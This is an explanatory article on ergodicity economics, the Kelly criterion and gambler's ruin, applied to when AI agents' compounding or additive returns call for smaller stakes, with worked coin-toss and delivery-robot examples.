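# When an AI agent's returns compound enough for ergodicity and Kelly arguments to apply

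## What do the ergodicity and Kelly arguments say?

Ergodicity and Kelly arguments are related lines of reasoning about repeated gambles, in which an agent, human or artificial, stakes part of its capital, takes the gain or loss, and then stakes part of whatever remains. Capital here means anything the agent carries from one decision to the next and can stake or lose, such as money, stock, a computing budget or access to a system. Both arguments imply that the agent should judge a gamble by how its capital grows over time, and should therefore take smaller risks than it would if it judged by average profit. Kelly's argument goes back to his *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), a paper on communication theory. The physicist Ole Peters began work on the ergodicity argument around 2006 and calls it ergodicity economics. According to the Santa Fe Institute, it borrows a concept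 that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced into thermodynamics in the 1870s.

### One coin toss, repeated in two ways

The standard example is a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the agent's stake, and tails takes away 40%. Suppose first that the agent stakes everything it has on every toss.

Capital of 100 becomes either 150 or 60, which averages 105, so expected capital grows by 5% a round. The expected value of a gamble is the average result over very many parallel runs, which physicists call the ensemble average. But the results within a single run multiply together. One head and one tail, in either order, turn 100 into 90, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A run with as many heads as tails therefore loses 10% every two rounds. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so the typical loss is about 5.1% a round.

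In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) list the four equally likely outcomes after two rounds. An agent that starts with 100 ends with 225, 90, 90 or 36. The average is 110.25, equivalent to 5% growth per round, but the agent ends up poorer in three of the four outcomes.

After 100 rounds, the mean is 131.5 times the starting capital, but the median run, with 50 heads, ends with about 0.005 times the start, so 100 euros become roughly 50 cents. Göll and Hug (2021), in *On a game of chance in Marc Elsberg's thriller 'GREED'*, calculated that an agent needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and that only 13.6% of runs get there. Their algebra also shows where the mean comes from. Weighting each run by its final capital has the same effect as tossing a coin that lands heads five times in seven, so more than half of the mean comes from runs with 71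 heads or more. A fair coin produces such a run about once in 60,000 attempts, and every such run ends with more than a million times the starting capital.

In the novel that prompted Göll and Hug's paper, gamblers in a Berlin bar work out the 5% average and accept a bet on this game. Their second mistake, which is unrelated to time, is to overlook the cap on the payout. The bet pays double the stake to anyone whose score ends above its starting point, however far above, so it excludes the very large gains that keep the average up. Göll and Hug put the expected loss at about 68% of the stake, even on a generous reading of what the losers get back. Without the cap, the gamblers would have been right about the expected value, but most of them would still have lost money.

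Now replay the same coin with a fixed stake. The agent puts up 100 each round, however rich or poor it has become, and wins 50 or loses 40. The expected gain is 5 a round. Over 100 rounds the mean gain is 500, and the median run, again the one with 50 heads, also gains 500. This time 45 heads suffice to finish ahead, and 86.4% of runs reach that number. The longer the run, the closer its average gain per round comes to 5: the usual deviation is about 4.5 after 100 rounds and 0.45 after 10,000. (All this assumes that the agent can always find the next 100. Running out of money is a separate hazard.)

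Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, plot both versions for the same sequence of heads and tails, starting from one dollar and running for 1,000 rounds. In the fixed-stake version, with wins of 50 cents and losses of 40, capital climbs towards the expected 51 dollars. In the version that stakes everything at the same percentages, a run with equal heads and tails ends with a fraction of a dollar that has 22 zeros after the decimal point. The versions differ only in whether gains and losses change the size of the next stake.

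Returns proportional to current capital are *compounding*, or multiplicative, because each round multiplies capital by some factor. Returns whose size does not depend on current capital are *additive*.

### What "ergodic" means

The *time average* of a quantity is its average over one very long run. A quantity is *ergodic* if its time average equals its expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann also require that the expected value stay constant over time and that the average over a run converge to it with probability one.

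The word "ergodic" describes particular quantities in a game, not the game as a whole. In the fixed-stake version, the gain per round is ergodic because its average over time and its average across agents are both +5. Total capital is not ergodic, because it keeps drifting upwards. When the agent stakes everything, the gain per round is not ergodic either, because it depends on how much the agent has. A win adds 50 for an agent with 100 and half a cent for an agent with one cent.

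In the compounding game, however, the logarithm of capital behaves just as money does in the fixed-stake game. Each head multiplies capital by 1.5, which adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to its logarithm at any level of wealth, and each tail subtracts 0.511. The logarithm therefore changes by an average of (0.405 − 0.511)/2 ≈ −0.053 per round, both across runs and along one run. This average is the *growth rate*. Converted back into a percentage, it is the 5.1% loss per round found above.

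### How much to stake

An agent facing the compounding toss need not choose between everything and nothing. Let it stake a share *f* of its capital each round and keep the rest aside. Heads then multiplies total capital by 1 + 0.5*f* and tails by 1 − 0.4*f*, and the growth rate is

g(*f*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1*f* − 0.2*f*²).

The logarithm is largest where the expression inside it is largest. Setting the derivative, 0.1 − 0.4*f*, to zero gives *f* = 0.25. This is the *Kelly fraction*, the share of capital to stake every round for the highest growth rate. At 25%, the expression equals 1.0125 and capital grows by about 0.6% a round. The expression falls back to 1 at *f* = 0.5, so an agent that stakes half its capital has no growth, because heads multiplies its capital by 1.25 and tails multiplies it by 0.8, which cancels the gain.

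| Share staked each round | Mean capital after 100 rounds (start = 1) | Median capital after 100 rounds | Growth per round | Runs that end ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.5 | +0.4% | 82% |
| 25% | 3.5 | 1.9 | +0.6% | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 46% |
| 75% | 39.7 | 0.15 | −1.9% | 31% |
| 100% | 131.5 | 0.005 | −5.1% | 14% |

Mean capital rises with every increase in the stake, so an agent that maximises expected value stakes everything. Median capital peaks at a stake of 25%. Capital grows fastest in the long run at the Kelly fraction, but this isn't the safest choice, because the smallest stake in the table has the highest share of runs that end ahead.

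The same steps show that if a bet gains *b* per unit staked with probability *p* and loses *a* with probability *q*, the Kelly fraction is (*pb* − *qa*)/(*ab*). The numerator is the *edge*, the positive expected return per unit staked. In the coin toss, the edge is 0.05, and dividing it by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 gives 0.25 again.

Larger stakes eventually reduce growth because variance rises faster than the expected return. The growth rate is roughly the expected return on total capital minus half the variance of that return, which is called the *variance drag*. In the coin toss, the expected return is 0.05*f* and the drag is about 0.1*f*², so doubling the stake doubles the expected return but quadruples the drag. The drag cancels about half of the expected return at a quarter stake and about all of it at a half stake.

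The formula also assumes that the agent knows its edge. If heads actually gains only 45%, the Kelly fraction drops to about 14%, and an agent that keeps staking 25% has a growth rate of only 0.06% a round. Professional gamblers have long allowed for such errors. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents bet repeatedly, cites Bill Benter, who bet on a large scale using Kelly's rule but deliberately staked only part of the amount it gave, to limit his exposure to estimation errors.

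### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly wanted a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before they become public. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything on each game and double the capital each time. If it is right only with probability *q*, staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler loses everything at the first false report. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, staking everything on each of ten bets gives an expected capital of 6.2 times the starting amount, but only a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

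The growth-maximising stake is now *q* − *p*, where *p* is now the probability of an error. For the 60% wire, this is 20% of capital, which gives growth of about 2% a bet. Kelly showed that the maximum growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals the information rate of the channel. He also proved that in an endless game, with probability one, a gambler who stakes this share will eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed share, and stay ahead. He conceded that if play stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He left open whether a strategy that varies the share during play could do better.

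Leo Breiman's 1961 paper, *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, largely closed that gap. Breiman allowed rivals to vary their stakes in any way, including in response to past results, and compared them with Kelly's strategy, which maximises the expected logarithm of capital. He showed that as the target sum grows very large, no rival reaches it in a shorter expected time, subject to a technical condition on the odds. He also showed that a rival whose strategy does not come close to Kelly's in the long run falls behind by a factor that grows without limit. Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that favourable games have a critical fraction. An agent's fortune grows without bound if it always stakes less than this fraction of its capital, and goes to zero if it always stakes more. For the coin toss above, the critical fraction is 50%, the stake at which growth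 is zero.

These results describe the long run. For a fixed number of tosses and a fixed target, Breiman found that a strategy other than Kelly's is most likely to reach the target, though he judged Kelly's to be a good approximation to it. A later paper, *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, shows that after any number of rounds, the ratio of a rival's capital to the Kelly player's has an expected value of at most one. If a rival stakes everything and the Kelly agent stakes 25% on the same tosses, heads multiplies the ratio of their capitals by 1.5/1.125, or 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. These average exactly 1, so the expected ratio doesn't grow, even though the rival has far more expected capital. In the median run, the rival ends 100 rounds with less than a three-hundredth of the Kelly agent's capital.

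None of these theorems applies to an agent that cannot reinvest its winnings. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should stake the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Kelly therefore names two "essential requirements" for the theory, that the player can reinvest profits and can vary the amount at stake.

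### Which transformation of wealth is ergodic

Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms of successive results add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that his choice had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. Peters and Gell-Mann turned his observation into a general procedure. They begin with how a gamble repeats, and look for a function of wealth whose change per round is ergodic. An agent that maximises the expected change in that function also does best over time.

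For additive returns, the function is wealth itself, and the procedure is to maximise expected gain, as Christiaan Huygens recommended in the seventeenth century. For compounding returns, the function is the logarithm of wealth, and the procedure gives the same answer as Kelly's. Peters and Adamou (2018) extend the method to a wider class of processes in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* and call the function the "ergodicity transformation".

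Economists had long used both functions as utility functions, which describe how much a person values different amounts of money. On that older view, a logarithmic utility expresses a cautious temperament. Peters and his co-authors derive the same caution from the agent's circumstances, and expect it to disappear when those circumstances change. Whether an agent ought to aim at long-run growth is disputed, but the procedure shows that a list of outcomes and probabilities does not settle how much to stake. With the same coin toss, the right stake is all of the permitted 100 in the fixed-stake version and a quarter of capital in the compounding one.

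Peters and Gell-Mann remark that an agent may choose its gambles but not how they repeat. Among people, Peters and Adamou suggest, someone who lives on wages and has no savings is closer to the additive case, and someone with a large invested fortune is closer to the compounding one. AI agents differ in much the same way. A program that trades with an account and keeps its profits there carries each result into the next decision. A program that completes a task, receives a score and starts the next task from the same position is more like Kelly's gambler with the weekly dollar. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, usually aims for the highest expected sum of rewards. Baumann and colleagues point out that this expected sum can be a poor guide to how a single agent fares when its later rewards depend on those it has already collected. So anyone who asks an AI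 agent to be cautious on Kelly's grounds first needs to know whether its results add or compound.

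## What makes an agent's returns compound, and when is the effect large enough to matter?

Whether an agent's results add or compound depends on what happens to its capital between decisions. Kelly required that the player can reinvest profits and vary the stake. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, uses a stricter condition, considering only "self-financing" investments, which reinvest every gain and loss, pay nothing out and receive no new deposits. Few AI agents fully meet this condition, so it helps to break it into separate questions about a deployment.

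1. What does the agent carry from one decision to the next? Money is the obvious case, but stock, unspent computing budget and access to a system also count if the agent can stake or lose them. A score that the agent cannot spend is not capital.
2. Does the size of the next stake depend on what the agent carries? An agent with 10,000 in its account that may only place orders of 100 has capital, but its results add.
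3. Do gains stay in play, or does the owner withdraw them?
4. Does anyone refill losses from outside? In a compounding process, a loss also shrinks every later stake. A refill removes that second cost.
5. Does a capacity limit stop stakes from growing? The limit may be the depth of a market, the number of customers or a cap that the owner has set.

An agent's returns compound fully if it carries its capital from one round to the next, stakes in proportion to that capital and keeps its gains, with no refills after losses and no ceiling on growth. These conditions can hold for a single agent but not for an owner who pools the results of many agents, or the reverse.

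### Two equations and the cases between them

Write C(t) for capital before a round. The two pure cases are

compounding: C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 + r)

additive: C(t+1) = C(t) + d

where r is the round's return on total capital and d is a payment. Both are random, and neither depends on how much the agent has.

Suppose the owner of a trading agent withdraws everything above 100 after each round but leaves losses in place, so that C(t+1) is the smaller of 100 and C(t) × (1 + r). The owner's income is a sum of withdrawals, but the arrangement is not additive, because after a loss the agent has less to stake until it has earned the money back. If it stakes everything on the earlier coin toss (heads adds 50% to the stake, tails takes away 40%), the account and the withdrawals both shrink towards zero. If it stakes 25%, it pays out about 0.6 a round indefinitely, and no other fixed share pays noticeably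 more. Because the account is capped at 100, all its long-run growth leaves as withdrawals, and the average payout per round is roughly 100 times the growth rate. The best stake is therefore close to the Kelly fraction.

Refills have a much larger effect. If the owner also tops the account up to 100 after each loss, the agent is like Kelly's gambler with the weekly dollar. It should stake the whole 100 each round, and it will earn an average of 5 a round after the cost of the refills.

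A fixed budget per task resets capital less often. Suppose an agent receives 100 at the start of each task, tosses the coin ten times and returns whatever is left. Results compound within a task, but the totals from separate tasks add. An owner who cares about the overall total should want the agent to stake everything on every toss, because the mean result per task is then 163, even though the median is 59. The expected total profit equals one standard deviation after about 30 tasks, but with 100 tosses per task, this takes more than 20 million tasks. Resets therefore make expected value the right guide in the long run, but if each task involves a lot of compounding, reaching the long run takes more tasks than any agent will complete.

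Resets may also come at random, for instance when an owner occasionally restores an account to its starting balance. *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting* (Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues, 2021) analyses compounding capital with such resets. The distribution of capital settles down, but the paper still classes the process as non-ergodic. Expected capital grows over a fixed period, whereas the growth rate of any single account tends to zero as time goes on. How well an average over many accounts matches the expected value depends on how often resets occur. If everything is staked on a bet with the coin toss's mean and variance, the paper's formulas imply that expected capital stays finite only if resets come more often than once in 20 rounds, and the variance of capital only if they come more often than about once in 3.3 rounds. Above the second frequency, the average over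 a large enough sample of accounts stays close to the expected value permanently.

When stakes have a ceiling, an agent's returns shift from compounding towards additive as its capital grows. If stakes on the coin toss are capped at 1,000 a round, an agent that starts with 100 and stakes 25% reaches the ceiling when its capital is 4,000, which takes about 600 rounds at the Kelly growth rate. From then on it stakes 1,000 and gains 50 a round on average, however rich it becomes. At a capital of 40,000, each stake is only 2.5% of what it has, and an agent that maximises growth behaves exactly like one that maximises expected value, since both stake the full 1,000.

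### A test on data

When a deployment's rules are unclear but its records are available, a regression can show whether returns compound. The regression is of the logarithm of the absolute change in capital on the logarithm of capital before the change. If returns compound, capital C changes by C × |r|, where r is the fractional return, so the logarithm of the change is log C + log |r| and the slope is 1. If returns are additive, the slope is 0 because the size of the change, |d|, doesn't depend on capital. For an agent that stakes everything on the coin toss, the slope is 1, since multiplying its capital by 100 also multiplies the size of its changes by 100.

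Peters and Adamou study processes whose random fluctuations are proportional to capital raised to a power η. The slope estimates η, so intermediate slopes are meaningful too. At η = ½, multiplying capital by 100 makes the fluctuations 10 times as large. The matching ergodicity transformation is the square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed as a utility function in 1728.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) use a closely related test in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. They plot the logarithm of the squared change against the reward accumulated so far, fit a smooth curve, and use it to compute a transformation for training their agents. Fitting a curve takes more data than fitting a straight line, but it also works when no single power fits.

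The following record shows the slope test on six tosses, first for an agent that stakes everything and then for one with a fixed stake of 100. (The second agent has to borrow 30 for the fourth toss.)

| Toss | Capital before, staking everything | Change | Capital before, fixed stake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 100 | +50 | 100 | +50 |
| Tails | 150 | −60 | 150 | −40 |
| Tails | 90 | −36 | 110 | −40 |
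| Heads | 54 | +27 | 70 | +50 |
| Heads | 81 | +40.5 | 120 | +50 |
| Tails | 121.5 | −48.6 | 170 | −40 |

The estimated slope is 0.76 when the agent stakes everything and −0.27 when the stake is fixed, with standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.14. The true slopes are 1 and 0, so six tosses are enough to tell the two cases apart but not to estimate either slope well.

A hundred tosses are enough to tell a slope of 0 from a slope of 1 only if the agent's capital changes a lot. An agent that stakes 1% of its capital on each toss typically ends with about 5% more than it started with, and the standard error of its slope is then around 0.5, which is too large to tell the two apart. The test's precision therefore depends on both the number of rounds and the range that capital has covered. Deposits and withdrawals also distort the result unless the analyst removes them first, because a withdrawal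 looks like a loss.

The slope can mislead because it reflects the agent's own policy as well as its situation. An agent that is free to reinvest but always stakes 100 produces a slope of 0, although its returns would compound if it changed its policy. An owner who raises the agent's betting limit every month, whatever the results, can produce a slope near 1 if capital happens to rise over the same period. Rounds that follow losses help distinguish these cases, because in a compounding deployment the stakes shrink again when capital falls.

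Some records do not fit a straight line. If an agent has a steady income and an invested balance, its changes are roughly constant in size while the balance is small and proportional to the balance once it is large, so the slope rises from 0 towards 1. Peters and Adamou derive a condition that a process must meet to have an ergodicity transformation. The condition links the average change to the size of the fluctuations. A process that combines steady income with proportional returns does not meet it, so neither the linear nor the logarithmic rule is exactly right for this agent. Which rule is closer depends on the size of the balance.

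### How much the drag takes

A slope of 1 shows that returns compound but not that the effect is worth worrying about. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann and colleagues name as an open problem the lack of a principled measure of "how non-ergodic" typical tasks are. For compounding returns, the variance drag provides a simple one. If an agent stakes a share f of its capital on a gamble with edge m and variance v per unit staked, then

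growth rate ≈ f × m − ½ × f² × v.

The drag (the second term) takes a share f × v/(2m) of the expected gain (the first term). Growth peaks at f = m/v, which is approximately the Kelly fraction, so the share lost to drag equals the stake divided by twice the Kelly fraction. For the coin toss, m is 0.05 and v is 0.45², or 0.2025, so growth peaks at a stake of 24.7%, close to the exact 25%.

*Leverage efficiency* (2011) applies the same formula to investors who borrow to invest more than they own. Their long-run growth eventually falls without limit as they borrow more. In Peters's illustrative market, returns are 5 percentage points higher than those of a safe asset, with a volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of 18%. Long-run growth is highest when the investor's position is 1.54 times their capital. Even an investor who borrows nothing therefore loses about a third of the extra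 return to drag.

The table gives exact values for the coin toss. The last column shows how many rounds it takes for accumulated growth or shrinkage to equal one standard deviation of luck.

| Share staked each round | Share of expected gain lost to drag | Rounds until growth equals luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 84 |
| 5% | 10% | 100 |
| 12.5% (half Kelly) | 25% | 144 |
| 25% (Kelly) | 50% | 323 |
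| 50% (double Kelly) | 100% | never |
| 100% | 205% | 76 (shrinkage) |

At a 1% stake, an agent that maximises growth would give up only about 2% of its expected gain to eliminate the risk. If a rule or a small market caps stakes at that level, this agent and one that maximises expected value both stake the most they can. A growth-maximising agent is therefore practically risk-neutral when its stakes are tiny, even if its returns compound. Peters and Gell-Mann accept the additive model for similar reasons when gambles are very small compared with wealth. There is no natural cut-off for what counts as tiny, but a tenth of the Kelly fraction is reasonable, since drag then takes about 5% of the expected gain.

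A stake is small only if it is small relative to the Kelly fraction, which can itself be tiny. If heads gains 40.5% instead of 50%, the edge falls to 0.25% and the Kelly fraction to 1.5%. A 1% stake then loses about a third of its gain to drag. An agent with a small edge can therefore overstake even when each bet looks negligible next to its balance.

An agent also has to consider all its open bets together. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calculates that an agent with two simultaneous, independent even-money bets, each with a 6% edge, should stake 5.98% on each, barely less than the 6% it would stake on one alone. But if both bets depend on the same event, the two stakes should total 6%. If a hundred agents or orders each stake 1% of a shared account on the same event, they are in effect staking the whole account.

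The drag formula also understates the effect of rare, large losses. Suppose that an agent gains 0.1% of its capital in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and loses half its capital in the remaining one. Its expected gain is about 0.05% a round, and half the variance comes to 25% of that. The exact calculation with logarithms gives a loss of 39%. Records may not help here, because 500 consecutive rounds have a 61% chance of containing no large loss at all. For such an agent, the largest possible loss matters more than the usual size of a bet. (If that loss is total, the agent faces an absorbing state, which matters even when returns only add up.)

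### How long the run has to be

Expected growth increases in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical deviation from it increases with the square root of that number. At the Kelly stake in the coin toss, the logarithm of capital rises by an average of 0.0062 a round, with a standard deviation of 0.112. After ten rounds, the expected growth of 0.06 is much smaller than the typical deviation of 0.35. The two become equal after about 320 rounds, and even then roughly one run in six has less capital than it started with. Expected growth reaches two standard deviations after about 1,300 rounds.

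At the Kelly stake, it takes about 4v/m² bets for expected log growth to equal one standard deviation, where m is the edge and v is the variance per bet. Halving the edge therefore quadruples that number. Thorp's example of an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning has an edge of 2% and a variance of almost 1, which gives about 10,000 bets. Thorp finds that after that many bets at the Kelly stake, a player still has a 16% chance of having lost money.

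It takes even longer to see which of two sensible stakes is better. In the same game, Thorp compares a player who bets the Kelly stake, 2% of capital, with one who stakes 1% or 3% on the same bets. After 10,000 bets, the Kelly player's expected lead is only half a standard deviation, and it takes 160,000 bets to reach two. The blackjack writer John Leib criticised the Kelly rule for taking so long to show its advantage. Thorp replies that a choice can matter even when its results are slow to appear. A player needs two million bets for an 84% chance that a game with a 1.1% edge has paid more than one with a 1% edge, but would still be foolish to choose the worse game.

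Thorp's reply is sound, but it assumes that the player already accepts growth as the measure of the better choice, just as everyone accepts that a larger edge is better. For an agent whose run ends after 50 rounds, theorems about what eventually happens with probability one guarantee very little. Staking far too much is easier to detect. Peters simulates an investment with a drift of 0.05 and a volatility of 0.45, the same values as in the coin toss when the player stakes everything. Luck dominates for about 75 time units before the downward trend does.

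Playing 320 rounds of the coin toss would take an agent an afternoon at one round a minute, but almost 27 years at one round a month. Trading more often shortens the wait only if every round brings a new edge. Splitting one position into smaller time steps divides its expected gain and its variance by the same factor, so the wait in days or years stays the same.

### Formal conditions for ergodic rewards

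Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Baumann and colleagues' 2026 paper gives conditions under which the rewards in such a process are ergodic. It assumes a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, a fixed policy, and rewards that depend only on the current action and transition.

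Suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other, does not move through them in a fixed cycle, and has a starting state that follows the long-run distribution of states. Then the average reward along a single run equals the expected reward at every step. If the starting state is arbitrary, the two averages still agree in the long run, provided that the agent always ends up in the same connected group of states. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a constant reward is ergodic in any environment.

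By the theorem, the rewards are ergodic in an example that Baumann and colleagues class as non-ergodic in the 2023 paper. The agent in the example moves at random between two states and receives +1 in one and −1 in the other. They class its rewards as non-ergodic because the variance of the total grows without limit. The total is a random walk, but the rewards are ergodic because the average reward per step tends to its expected value, zero.

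The theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend on history. In the coin toss, the next reward depends on everything the agent has won or lost so far. Adding wealth to the state restores the Markov property, but wealth keeps spreading out and never settles into a long-run distribution. Baumann and colleagues compare a controller that keeps a water tank near a set level with a robot that has to travel as far as possible. The tank's states settle into a long-run distribution, but the robot's distance from the start should not. The theorem's conditions also fail if the environment changes over time, or seems to because other agents in it are learning.

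Ergodicity can also fail when an agent's possible states are disconnected. In the paper's example, a delivery robot may end up in a small town or a big city, where its risks of destruction differ. A policy chosen for its average result across both places may be wrong in either, so the robot should use the policy that suits the place it is in. There is no Kelly fraction in this case because nothing compounds. Kelly's advice requires stakes that grow and shrink with capital, as well as a non-ergodic task.

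In *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) model compounding by multiplying rewards along a path instead of adding them. They show that if every state can reach every other, the product grows without limit on almost every path when the average logarithm of the reward is positive, and shrinks to zero when it is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, capital triples at each step and the run then stops with probability one half. The run is sure to end and lasts two steps on average, but the expected final capital is infinite. If an owner gave an agent a fixed budget for each of many such tasks, the average result would never converge.

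Baier and colleagues also describe a choice between two actions. The first doubles the agent's capital, then has a 40% chance of doubling it again, and repeats until a doubling fails. The second quadruples the capital. The first action multiplies capital by 6 on average, compared with 4 for the second, but it produces only 1⅔ doublings on average, while the second always produces two. If the agent faces this choice in separate tasks with a fresh budget each time, the first action earns more in total. If it carries its capital from one choice to the next, always choosing the first action will almost surely leave it with less than always choosing the second in the long run.

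## Can returns that only add up still call for avoiding ruin?

If an agent's gains and losses only add up, the growth argument gives it no reason to prefer small stakes. But the additive model that Peters and Gell-Mann use lets capital fall without limit, while most agents can be forced to stop. For example, a company can run out of cash, a crowd can wreck a robot, or an owner can withdraw an agent's access. An *absorbing state* is one that an agent cannot leave, and *ruin* is an absorbing state in which the agent can earn nothing more.

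Ruin makes rewards non-ergodic even if nothing compounds. An agent that runs the same risk of ruin in every round will almost surely be ruined eventually, but in any given round, a large enough group of such agents will still include some that are earning. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states, such as ruin, separately from rewards that depend on earlier rewards, as in the coin toss. Popular accounts tend to conflate the two. For example, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, likens the compounding coin toss to repeated Russian roulette.

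In both games the average result is good but almost every player does badly, though the reasons for caution differ. In the coin toss, staking everything maximises expected value, so an agent needs some other criterion, such as growth, to justify a smaller stake. In the game with ruin, maximising expected value is often enough to justify caution, as long as the calculation includes everything the agent would have earned later had it not been ruined.

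### The gambler's ruin formula

Suppose that an agent bets one unit at a time, winning a unit with probability *p* and losing one with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and has to stop for good when it reaches zero. Let *r* be the chance that an agent with a single unit is ever ruined. Either it loses the first bet, or it wins and later loses two units, one after the other. So *r* = *q* + *pr*², which has the solutions 1 and *q*/*p*. The second applies if *p* is above one half. An agent with *i* units has to lose a unit *i* times over, so

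probability of ruin = (*q*/*p*)^*i* if *p* > ½, and 1 otherwise.

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, gives an example with a 55% chance of winning each bet and 10 starting units. The probability of ruin is (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%. It would be 1.8% with 20 units and 82% with one unit.

The edge is 0.1 units a bet however much capital the agent has, but an agent that maximises its expected final capital should still turn down some favourable gambles. Suppose it has 1,000 of these bets ahead and is first offered an extra gamble with an even chance of winning 6 units or losing 5. If it has 10 units, it should decline, because falling to 5 would raise its probability of ruin from 13% to 37%. It can expect to finish with about 98 units if it declines and about 91 if it accepts. If it has 50 units, it should accept, since ruin is very unlikely either way.

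Rodríguez Raposo and Coello Pulido (2021), in *Ergodicity transformation for additive-ruin wealth dynamic*, find the same pattern using Peters's method. When they add a ruin state to additive returns, the matching ergodicity transformation is a linear function plus an exponential one. Without the ruin state, it would be linear. An agent that follows this transformation refuses some gambles with positive expected value at certain levels of wealth and accepts them at others. The exponential part has the same form as the gambler's ruin probability, which shrinks by a constant factor with each extra unit of capital.

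But counting future earnings does not always make the smallest stake best. Suppose the agent with 10 units may stake up to 10 on each bet. If it always stakes 10, it has only an 18% chance of avoiding ruin, but its expected gain in the long run is 0.18 units a bet, compared with 0.09 if it always stakes one. It does better still in the long run by staking one unit until it has 100 and then staking 10. With this plan, it avoids ruin in about 75% of runs, and in those runs it goes on to earn an average of one unit a bet. But the first stage takes around 900 bets, so over a few hundred bets, always staking 10 earns more on average.

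Companies face a similar choice. *Risk vs. Profit-Potential* (Radner and Shepp, 1996) models a firm whose earnings add to a cash reserve and which goes bankrupt when the reserve reaches zero. The firm maximises its expected dividends, discounting later ones, and has no aversion to risk as such. Its best policy is to pay nothing until the reserve reaches a critical level and then pay out everything above that level. When the reserve is low, the firm picks the operating strategy with the least volatility relative to its expected earnings, and it moves to riskier strategies as the reserve grows.

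This firm still eventually goes bankrupt with probability one, as Dutta and Radner (1999) explain in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. A firm can't pay out money it keeps in reserve, so a profit-maximising firm never lets its reserve grow past the critical level, and a run of losses eventually exhausts it. A firm that pays out at a steady rate below its average earnings has some chance of surviving forever. If new firms differ enough in their behaviour, after a long time practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profit. Maximising expected value can therefore make an agent careful near ruin without making survival its overriding aim.

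### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open their paper with the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where somebody wrecks the robot on one trip in a hundred, on average. The safe route takes 20 steps. A successful direct trip earns 90 points, so the average is 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, while one that takes the safe route can keep working indefinitely.

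The example illustrates non-ergodic rewards, but expected value is enough to solve it. The robot makes its second direct trip only if it survives the first, its third only if it survives the first two, and so on. Over *n* planned trips, the expected total for the direct route is

89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(*n*−1)) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^*n*).

This total can never exceed 8,910 points, while the safe route's total, 80*n*, keeps growing.

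| Planned trips | Expected total, always direct | Total, always safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 |

The safe route moves ahead at the 23rd trip. The figure of 89 points is misleading because it includes only the one delivery lost when the robot is destroyed, not all the later deliveries it can no longer make. The expected total, which is the usual objective in reinforcement learning, includes those later losses, so the robot can choose correctly without a time average.

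The robot can do better still by switching routes partway through a run. Going direct gains 9.1 points on the current trip but carries a 1% chance of losing all future earnings, so it is worthwhile only when those earnings are expected to be below 910 points, which is the case on the last 11 trips. On a run of 22 trips, the best plan is therefore 11 safe trips followed by 11 direct ones, for an expected total of about 1,812 points.

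These numbers hold only if both routes allow the same number of deliveries and a point earned later is worth as much as one earned now. If another parcel is always waiting, the direct route allows twice as many deliveries in the same time, and the safe route earns more only after about 1,900 time steps. Reinforcement learning also usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below one. With a factor below about 0.92 per trip, future earnings are never worth 910 points to the robot, so it should take the direct route every time, however long the run.

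### When ruin is not final

Now suppose that the owner can buy a new robot after each loss and carry on. If a replacement costs *C* points, the direct route earns an average of 89.1 − 0.01*C* per trip for as long as the owner keeps replacing robots. This exceeds 80 whenever *C* is below 910. At a cost of 500 points the direct route brings in 84.1 a trip, and the owner should use it forever, losing a robot about once in every hundred trips. At 2,000 points it brings in only 69.1, and the safe route is better. (If another parcel is always waiting, the break-even cost rises to 4,910.)

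Each robot's working life is as short as before, and its own rewards are still non-ergodic. But the loss is no longer final for the owner, who loses something but keeps earning. Ruin therefore calls for special caution only if it is final for whoever bears the loss. If an owner can restart an AI agent from a copy, a crash does little harm unless it also destroys something the copy cannot restore, such as money or a customer's data.

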